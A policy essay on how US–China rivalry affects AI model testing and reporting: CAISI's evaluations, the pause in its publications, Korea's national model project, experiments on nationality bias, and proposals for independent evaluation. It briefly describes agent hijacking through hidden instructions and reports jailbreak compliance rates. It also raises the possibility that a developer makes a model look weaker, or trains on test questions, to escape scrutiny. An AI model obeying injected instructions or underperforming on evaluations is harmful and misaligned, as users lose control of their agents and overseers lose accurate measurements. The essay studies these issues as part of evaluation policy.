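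CAISI's September findings on security were more serious for anyone using the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries them out instead of its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American comparison models. Gaps of that size are hard to explain by details of the test. In this case, national rivalry gave the public information that DeepSeek had strong reasons not to publicise.

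CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was less one-sided. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

That comparison needs care because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters the developer had added. Z.ai may also have filters on its own service, and CAISI warned that tests there might give different results. CAISI's approach makes sense for judging what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it is less useful for comparing Z.ai's paid service with Anthropic's.

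### The censorship results

CAISI tested for censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how often the answers agreed with party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A single score for the model would have hidden most of this variation between languages.

Other American officials had run similar tests. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes a memo on how they scored Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 on whether the models engaged with a question and how closely their answers followed Beijing's positions. The Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to support China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. The memo also said that each new version showed more signs of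 censorship. CAISI's results agree for DeepSeek, whose R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but Kimi's low score in English was an exception to the trend.

A test built from one party's talking points can only make models from that party's country look bad, and this one would miss any political faults in American models. MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, pointed out that CAISI's four American comparison models did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Grok, the American model with the worst reputation, might well have done fine on questions about Taiwan, but readers of the September report could compare DeepSeek's politics only with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

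By summer 2026 the censorship results no longer appeared. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about their absence in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He reminded Lutnick that the administration's own plan required the tests, and asked whether CAISI would run them on future Chinese models.

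The GLM-5.2 report supports his claim, since it has no section on censorship. But CAISI described the report's scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, so its staff may not have run the test. The June instruction to stop publishing cannot explain the change, because CAISI had already left censorship out of the domains listed in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, published on 1 May. The test's disappearance is one of the few pieces of evidence that the government is not interested only in making Chinese models look bad, since such a government would have kept a test that takes few resources to run and that Chinese models reliably fail.

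### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

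A sensible argument for secrecy is that a precise account of what a model can do, and of which safeguards fail, could help an attacker choose a tool. But the same argument applies to Chinese models, perhaps more strongly, since anyone can download them. CAISI still went on to report publicly that GLM-5.2, a free model, never refused to help develop attacks. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished this version at least five weeks after the reported instruction. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 and its report on GLM-5.3 followed.

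The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI seems to have stopped publishing only some of it, and has also released a draft guide to evaluation practices, which is open for comment until February 2027.

In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications included no assessment of an American model published since June. The list appears to be incomplete, because it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it could also omit an assessment of an American model. Still, CAISI's public model evaluations since the instruction have most likely all been of Chinese models.

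But the imbalance predates the instruction, since the reports of September 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 were also about Chinese models. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, ran the most recent published pre-release government test of an American model, jointly with the British.

Contracts may explain much of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI did not need permission to download GLM-5.2 and publish its findings.

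CAISI also publishes American scores. The most dangerous result in its GLM-5.2 report's table was Mythos Preview's 57 percent on ExploitBench, against 21 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI uses American models in these reports as the standard that a Chinese model fails to reach, and in that role a high cyber score looks good. The public doesn't get a report about an American model's weaknesses. Neither the security argument nor the contracts fully explain that, since CAISI published safeguard results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when they made a useful contrast.

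Bureaucratic rivalry is another possibility. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI had also lost two directors in four months. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. That would be a commercial influence on publication rather than a national one, and the AP story gives no example of an altered finding.

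### Using China to argue for openness

The people who asked CAISI to resume publishing also cited the race with China. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. He agreed that the government should protect critical infrastructure and praised the National Security Agency's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that businesses had learned from CAISI's reports which Chinese models to avoid.

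The press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Budd asked CAISI to publish its research in general, "to the extent possible", but the examples in his letter were reports on Chinese models. Following his argument would lead to more reports on Chinese models, which CAISI continued to publish.

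Khanna asked why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders, why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why officials had blocked assessment reports. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer. But he too argued mostly in terms of China, citing estimates that Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

A Republican and a Democrat both used national rivalry to argue for more disclosure, while the administration used national security to argue for less. This case suggests that competition between countries doesn't always push governments in one direction.

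### A benchmark nobody can see

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Three departments must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, then decides whether a model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a licensing requirement.

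A secret benchmark avoids some problems of a public leaderboard, which is an advantage when measuring dangerous abilities. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, and they have no rank to put in a press release. Ministers can't legally boast about the results either.

Classifying test results keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. A faulty result like the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 might go uncorrected if it were classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related objection, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

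A high score would also bring a developer a month of government scrutiny instead of publicity. That might tempt a company to make its model look weaker, though a company that objected to the scrutiny could more easily decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined.

The secrecy also covers the rules of the process. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details remained confidential. The White House finalised its AI testing framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the White House declined to hand them over, according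 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the rules for taking part. In Dye's theory of disclosure, people with bad news benefit most from staying silent when nobody else knows whether they have any news to report. The public can't tell which American models the government has tested, so it can't conclude anything from a missing result.

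### What developers changed

Z.ai is the developer most likely to have changed what it reports in response to government tests. CAISI noted that the company had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI then published a score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, its model card included ExploitBench and two other cyber benchmarks.

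The order of events is consistent with a foreign government's test having changed what a Chinese developer reported, but it isn't strong evidence. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and Z.ai had a code-scanning service to promote. Z.ai had also published a cyber score for GLM-5 before CAISI's report. Any influence was only partial, because CAISI had published safeguard results too and the GLM-5.3 card has none.

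The hijacking results don't establish a second effect. DeepSeek's models did very badly in 2025 and GLM-5.2 did well in 2026, but the models come from different companies, and CAISI described different attacks. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, because customers in any country who let agents read their email want protection from it.

OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British government's tests therefore changed what American developers report about their own models' faults. Britain is a friendly country with no leading developer of its own to favour, but UK AISI also had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so resources may matter more than neutrality.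 CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies fixed without naming it.

### Buying models and controlling exports

Governments could make scores matter much more by buying or banning models because of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Trump turned the Action Plan's rule on biased models into an executive order on federal purchasing the day the plan was released. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for a federal AI platform called USAi. Both give developers a reason to run tests that officials care about. But the purchasing rule concerns political neutrality and does not reward leaderboard rank, so a developer that tests its model for bias because of the rule is responding to the government as a customer.

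Arguments about China rely mainly on estimates of how far its AI lags behind America's. Mahmood, testifying to the House committee in April 2026, began with the estimate that Chinese AI was about seven months behind, then turned to what he called China's campaign to steal American AI. Supporters of American restrictions can cite a seven-month lag as evidence that the restrictions are working and should continue, or that they are failing and should be tightened. Opponents can argue that such a short delay isn't worth the lost sales. Because the same figure can support all of these positions, its appearance in testimony is evidence of its rhetorical use, not of its effect.

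The most visible use of export controls against a developer in 2026 involved an American company, when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both cases concerned what the models could do. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

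An American developer could conclude from this that it can lose weeks of sales if it gains a reputation for dangerous ability. Chinese supercomputing centres stopped submitting their machines to the TOP500 for what was apparently a similar reason, the fear of American sanctions. If American developers now began to leave cyber scores out of their model cards, fear of their own government would be as plausible an explanation as rivalry with China.

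### State-backed testing in China and the Emirates

China's state-backed institutes run public test suites as well. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs Fangsheng. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass. FlagEval and OpenCompass have ranked foreign models alongside Chinese ones.

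In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory also published evaluations of dangerous capabilities in leading models from both countries, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. It reported that no model had crossed its "red lines", the levels it considers intolerable, although many had reached lower warning levels. The laboratory develops models itself, so it isn't neutral. But it is a state-backed Chinese institute that published risk findings about Chinese models, and CAISI has not recently done the same for American ones.

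An early case of a government-funded developer advertising a rank comes from the United Arab Emirates. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, part of Abu Dhabi's government research council, promoted its Falcon 40B model as the world's top-ranked, based on its first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. The institute charged no royalties for the model, so immediate sales are a weaker explanation for this promotion than for promotion by Moonshot or OpenAI.

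Researchers soon noticed that LLaMA 65B's score on the MMLU exam was much lower on the leaderboard than Meta had reported. Hugging Face investigated and found that different programs for running the exam gave different results. Falcon beat LLaMA by 52.7 percent to 48.8 with the leaderboard's program, but lost by 55.8 percent to 63.6 with the exam's original code. The institute had not caused the error, and nothing suggests that it chose its tests to exploit it. The national boast came after the score and did not change the testing.

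### South Korea's 95 percent target

South Korea has gone furthest in tying rewards to how its models compare with foreign ones. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. The teams were LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry supplies computing power and data, reviews the teams about every six months and eliminates some each time. It set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest leading foreign models.

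The first review ended in January 2026. LG led in all three parts of the assessment, with 90.2 points out of 100.

| Part of the assessment | Maximum points | LG's points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 |
| Review by experts | 35 | 31.6 |
| Review by users | 25 | 25.0 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 10 were for tests by a Korean government agency, 20 for international benchmarks that every team took, and 10 for international benchmarks specific to each team. Safety had no separate weight in this breakdown.

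The 95 percent target is easier to reach on some benchmarks than on others. CAISI's results put Kimi K2 Thinking at 99 percent of GPT-5's score on MMLU-Pro, 96 percent on GPQA and 101 percent on SMT 2025, so it would meet the target on all three. It would miss the target on SWE-Bench Verified, at 89 percent, and on Cybench, at 54 percent. When scores are high, a model can also meet the target with a much higher error rate than the leader's. If the leading model answers 95 percent of questions correctly, another model needs only 90.25 percent, which means almost twice as many mistakes.

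A team judged this way benefits from benchmarks on which the leading models already score close to the maximum. There is no good evidence that any Korean team chose its tests for that reason, and the common benchmarks limit how far a team could do so. The target does seem to have affected how results were presented to the public. LG announced that its K-EXAONE model averaged 72 points on 13 benchmarks, which was 104 percent of the score of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B and 103 percent of that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. LG thus reported its results as percentages of foreign models' results, as the ministry had done in its target, and it chose open-weight models for the comparison, which were weaker than the best closed ones. Both choices would also have made sense in an ordinary launch, since customers could have downloaded either rival.

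The disputes were more about independence than scores. The ministry required teams to build their own models from scratch, but Naver Cloud had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained parameters. Its total score was high enough to advance, but the ministry eliminated it for failing the independence requirement. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score. It then reopened the competition for one more place, which went to a smaller company, Motif Technologies.

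The head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one of Z.ai's. Upstage responded by showing its training records at a public session, and the accuser later apologised for raising the claim without enough checking. Companies seldom let outsiders see such records. The national motive is unusually easy to identify in this case, because Upstage risked losing its place in a national project and the rule at issue exists only because the government wanted a Korean model. That motive led Upstage to disclose more about where its model came from. Nothing comparable happened with safety tests, for which the project offered no such reward.

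## What interviews and experiments show

Outside the Korean project, the public record mostly shows what developers did but not why. To find out why, researchers can interview the people who decide what to test and report, or run an experiment that changes one detail, such as the country on a label, and see whether anyone behaves differently.

### What evaluation staff say about missing results

Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in developers' reporting of social impacts and interviewed ten people about those gaps in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States and none were in China.

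The company staff gave mostly commercial and practical reasons. One American who worked on model design said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An evaluator in France blamed a lack of meaningful tests and the time it takes to design new ones. A developer at an American non-profit struggled to estimate emissions because some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal even the zip codes of their data centres, for fear of helping competitors.

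In the published quotations, no one gives competition with another country as a reason. The closest remark comes from the same model designer, who said that bias was "something we downplay" in "the current political climate". The designer probably meant American domestic politics, perhaps the Trump administration's plan, then two months old, to require political neutrality in federal AI contracts. If so, a government influenced what a company emphasised, but no foreign rival was involved.

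Still, the lack of any mention of China is weak evidence that rivalry doesn't matter. The interviewers suggested time, legal risk, reputation, investors and resources as possible barriers, but their question guide didn't mention foreign competitors. Few people would also think of China first when discussing the interview topics, such as bias and energy use. Someone explaining why a company withheld a cyber test might answer differently. A study of such cases could usefully reuse the guide's question about whether the company ran evaluations that it left out of its model card, and why.

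### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed people who use leaderboards rather than people who build models. They recruited eight computer scientists through the University of Waterloo in Canada: five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Seven knew that companies can game fixed benchmarks, and one cited Meta's Llama 4 episode. According to the study, all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

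That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviews. The interviewers showed participants examples of leaderboards and explained recent research on leaderboards' fragility to anyone who hadn't heard of it, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interviews.

Seven of the eight academics chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. If business customers do the same, a high rank leads to fewer direct sales than developers might hope, and it may have more influence on politicians who know a model only by its rank. Eight academics are too few to establish this. The published interviews don't mention rivalry between countries, but again nobody asked about it. One participant did worry about regional and cultural bias among the people who vote on leaderboards, and four wanted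 leaderboards to disclose who those voters are.

### When only the stated nationality changes

Experiments can isolate the effect of nationality better than interviews can. The largest one used language models as judges. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, each write 50 short statements per topic on 24 social and political topics, 4,800 in all. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no information about the author. The others attributed the same text to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

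When no author was stated, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pair of models. It fell when the researchers attributed the text to a person from China. DeepSeek's Chinese model had the largest average drop, about 6 points across all topics. On politics and international relations, its ratings fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

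The models' ratings seem to have depended on whether an opinion suited the author's country, not simply on hostility to China. Germani and Spitale found no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese authors. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly cut its rating of a statement favouring universal public healthcare from 95 percent to zero when the supposed author was American. This matters for benchmarks in which a language model grades essays or political answers, but hardly at all for those that check whether a program runs.

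People reacted less to a label in an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In April 2026, 403 American adults read about a new chatbot and then debated with it for three rounds. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", a product of American innovation, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", a product of Chinese innovation. Both groups were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's initial position.

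The Chinese label lowered people's trust in the chatbot's goodwill and integrity by 0.26 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person shown the American label would trust the chatbot more than a random person shown the Chinese label about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label made no difference. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the same in both groups. The debates moved people about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label had no detectable effect on this shift. The researchers could rule out an effect on persuasion of 0.28 standard deviations or more, so an effect as large as the one on trust remains just possible. However, the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on persuasion as if it had one.

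This experiment comes close to directly testing how national framing affects the public, because its introduction described the chatbot as showing the forefront of its country's AI research. This did not make Americans think the American model was more capable. But each participant saw only one chatbot and never had to choose between two.

Other studies suggest that an AI's nationality matters for some purposes and not others. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers preferred their own country's AI for content about their own country, but had no preference for content about a foreign one. *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (Chua and Han, 2026), a smaller experiment with 139 responses, found that whether an AI fact-checker was American or Chinese affected how credible people considered the news it had flagged.

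*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China who used both domestic and foreign AI. Those with more trust in institutions also trusted DeepSeek more relative to ChatGPT. The survey can't show that nationality was the cause, because the researchers didn't randomly assign nationality labels and the two products differ in many ways. A student interviewed for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* used DeepSeek to keep data from the American government, but used ChatGPT for complaints about her university to keep them from the Chinese government. She chose based on who might read her messages, which leaderboards don't measure.

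### What hidden names do for a leaderboard

Arena's blind voting should keep most of these label effects out of its ratings. If voters could see the names, even a modest effect would matter. Suppose two models are equally good, but showing their countries shifted the vote from 50–50 to 55–45. Under Arena's formula, that would produce a 35-point gap, nearly as large as the American lead in March 2026.

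Even when a leaderboard hides a model's name, an answer that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan gives voters a strong clue about where the model comes from. Voters may also prefer answers that suit their own language and society, so a leaderboard with mostly American voters could favour American models even if no voter guessed a model's nationality. Some of the Waterloo researchers wanted voters' locations disclosed, which would help readers judge this possibility.

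The same problem arises when language models do the judging. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested models on invented countries. Alibaba's Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral's model rated Bretherland highest. Removing developers' names from the answers might therefore not be enough to prevent bias on political questions. The bias varies among Chinese models. A model from 01.AI, one of the four developers tested, shifted against China.

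### Messages about a race with China

National rivalry could also affect testing indirectly, if talk of a race reduced public support for safety rules. The most relevant experiment is an old one from *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a nationally representative American survey that the research group GovAI published in January 2019. GovAI randomly assigned people to read one of three short articles, or none. One article quoted a security official on staying ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work to cooperate with China.

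The message about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. But everyone in the survey, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning, so the experiment tested the added effect of a patriotic message on people who had just heard about a race. No question covered safety tests at home, although the statement on cooperation gave common safety standards as an example. GovAI (2019) called its findings more suggestive than conclusive.

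Newer surveys don't fill the gap, because they didn't vary the message. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 survey that used a forced choice, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can hold both views, and the wording of a forced choice can affect the answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in seven countries, including the United States and China, on average favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation, but that study didn't give them a message about a race.

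Politicians now make a more specific argument than the one GovAI tested. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Researchers could show half of a sample that quote and the other half an argument against regulation that doesn't mention China, then ask both groups whether developers should have to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The added effect might be small because so many Americans already care about leading.

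### The missing experiment

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment on how national framing affects what developers test or publish. The studies above examined users, voters and language models, rather than the people who decide what goes into a model card.

A feasible experiment would recruit people who run or write up evaluations. Each would receive the same file on an invented model, with twelve test results, some good and some bad, including a failed safety test. They would choose five results for the release announcement, decide which of the others to put in the model card, and divide 20 days of staff time between further capability and safety tests. These choices correspond to what a developer emphasises, publishes and tests.

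The only difference between versions would be a cover memo, which would describe a close competitor as either American or Chinese and say that either customers or government officials were waiting for the results. The competitor's scores, price, market share and open-weight status would stay the same, because participants might otherwise assume that a Chinese competitor was cheaper or easier to download. If American staff hid the failed safety test more often when the competitor was Chinese, commercial pressure would be a poor explanation. If they hid it equally often, rivalry of any kind would be enough to explain it. Researchers should also run the study in China, with the countries reversed.

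The main obstacle is finding enough people. Suppose that half of the participants would publish the failed test when the competitor is domestic, and 35 percent when it is foreign. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 340 people, half in each group. Leading developers may not employ that many people in such jobs, or may not let them take part. Adding staff from smaller companies and outside evaluators would help, though these people may face less political pressure. Researchers could instead give each person several invented models with different memos. This would require far fewer people, but participants could more easily guess the purpose of the study.

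Participants might also behave better in a study than at work, where lawyers and press officers influence decisions. To observe real decisions, an outside evaluator could write to developers of open-weight models before publishing a comparison and ask each for its missing safety results. A random half of the letters would say that the published table will group models by company, and the other half would say that it will group them by country. The evaluator would then count how many developers in each group send results. With about 25 developers per group, though, the experiment would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50 to 15 percent in the share that send results.

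## Proposals for independent evaluation

Evaluators can try to improve how developers report scores without first establishing their motives, because hiding a poor score misleads readers whether the developer wants to please shareholders or ministers. The harmful practices are choosing tests after seeing the results, publishing only the good results, and training on the test questions. An outside evaluator may also work for a government that wants a particular result. Most proposals address one or two of these problems, and some make another one worse.

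### Fuller reports of each test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies to draw up the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which Reed and colleagues later applied to three American model cards. To meet all 28 criteria, a developer must explain which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model it used, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. It must also give scores with margins of error, compare them with human scores or explain why it can't, and say how the results led to its conclusions. Each criterion is worth one point, half a point or nothing.

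One sample entry concerns a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. An invented developer writes that it registered its interpretation of the scores with an outside party before running the test, so it can't quietly change that interpretation after seeing the result. A score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A score of 60 percent or more would be minor evidence that it has the skill, and would require further tests. The developer adds that about 30 percent of the questions cover techniques an attacker probably wouldn't need.

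In another sample entry, an invented model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 63.7 percent with extra software, more computing power and the best of five answers. A company that wanted its model to look harmless could publish only the lower score. Under STREAM, it must either report such variations or say that it tried none.

But McCaslin and colleagues apply the criteria only to tests that appear in a single document. A developer could run ten weapons tests, report only the three most reassuring ones, and earn full marks for all three by describing them perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues do invite developers to mention other important evidence, and one sample answer refers to 12 threat scenarios that the invented company tested privately. Readers could not tell if a real company had left that sentence out.

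*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects scores developers and outsiders have already published and shows readers what is missing. Developers don't have to fill in a new form. By June 2026 the software had gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, including 213 results on 118 benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Question | Entry for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
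| Could someone repeat the test? | 202 of the 213 results lack at least one basic setting |
| How well documented are the benchmarks? | 93 percent complete for 64 of them, 11 percent for the rest |
| Who reported the results? | OpenAI 27, others 186 |
| Do the reports agree? | On MATH-500, a mathematics test, scores range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent |

Published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 disagree, so a rival could make its own model look better in a launch table by citing the 84.7 percent figure. Reuel and colleagues found similar disagreement where they could compare scores from several organisations, with 94 of 181 comparisons differing by more than their 5 percent threshold. Such checks are rarely possible, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs.

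Readers can't detect a hidden test from the cards either. The cards have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left most decisions made before a test to separate registration systems, because such decisions are seldom published. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as evidence of good testing.

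Both schemes are cheap for developers. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and the only expense is staff time. A Chinese company could meet STREAM without giving foreigners access to its model. But when details are too hazardous to publish, an outside body, such as a government AI institute, has to vouch for them. American readers might not accept that assurance from a Chinese institute, or Chinese readers from CAISI.

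### Lists of tests fixed in advance

A developer that published its best five results out of 20 could show an average lead of 2.4 points over an equal rival by chance alone. If it names the five benchmarks before running them, its expected lead is zero. Chance still affects any single launch, but if each result has a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, the average of five independent results has a standard deviation of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, so a lead of 2.4 points would arise by chance less than once in 200 launches.

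CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, similarly tells evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

A promise to report results on tests named in advance is much less useful when a developer makes it about its own model, because the developer can run all 20 tests in private and then register only the best five. An outside evaluator who names the tests before getting access to the model can't do this, so the method suits third parties better. Anyone can make such a promise about an open-weight model before its release, and the developer doesn't have to do anything.

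A fixed list of tests also goes out of date. GPQA-Diamond no longer distinguishes the leading models, so an evaluator that kept it for consistency would learn little from it. But replacing tests can itself change the reported gap, as may have happened when CAISI changed its tests in July 2026. Statistical offices face the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and one solution is to measure the old and new baskets together for a period. CAISI could similarly publish the gap on both the old and new lists whenever it changes its tests.

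None of this removes an agency's national stake in the results. An agency can choose a list of tests that favours its own country's models, commit to it months ahead and then stick to it. For a comparison between the United States and China, it would be better for each side to nominate half of the tests.

### Questions the developer never sees

Held-out benchmarks are meant to keep developers from training on the test questions, but evaluators can easily reveal the questions by running the test. To test a closed model, they usually send the questions to the developer's computers in readable form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on the questions. Running the model elsewhere would avoid the problem, but companies almost never share a closed model's trained parameters. *Ensuring mutual privacy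 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test in which neither side had to reveal confidential material to the other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from MLCommons, a benchmark consortium. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions.

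MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the procedure. Google and AVERI first approve the code to be run. Each may hide proprietary parts from the other, but hidden parts can use only approved functions, none of which can send data over the network. Google then loads the encrypted model, and AVERI loads its encrypted questions, into a secure enclave. This is a protected area whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The hardware certifies that the enclave is running the approved code. The answers go only to the party that both sides agreed on beforehand. In this case, AVERI alone decrypted and graded them.

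The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review cost more. The pilot fell short of the design because some of Google's code remained uninspected and Google's own services signed the certificate, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip, and larger models will need the method to work across many chips.

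AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot thus addressed training on the test but not selective publication. That was reasonable for a first trial, but a developer could use the same process to obtain rigorous results and publish only the favorable ones.

Keeping questions private also hides their mistakes. FutureHouse found the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions. An error in CAISI's private PortBench could go unnoticed for years. One remedy is for evaluators to publish each set of questions after its last use, so that outsiders can find the faults, even if late. MLCommons already keeps reserve sets so that it can rotate its questions.

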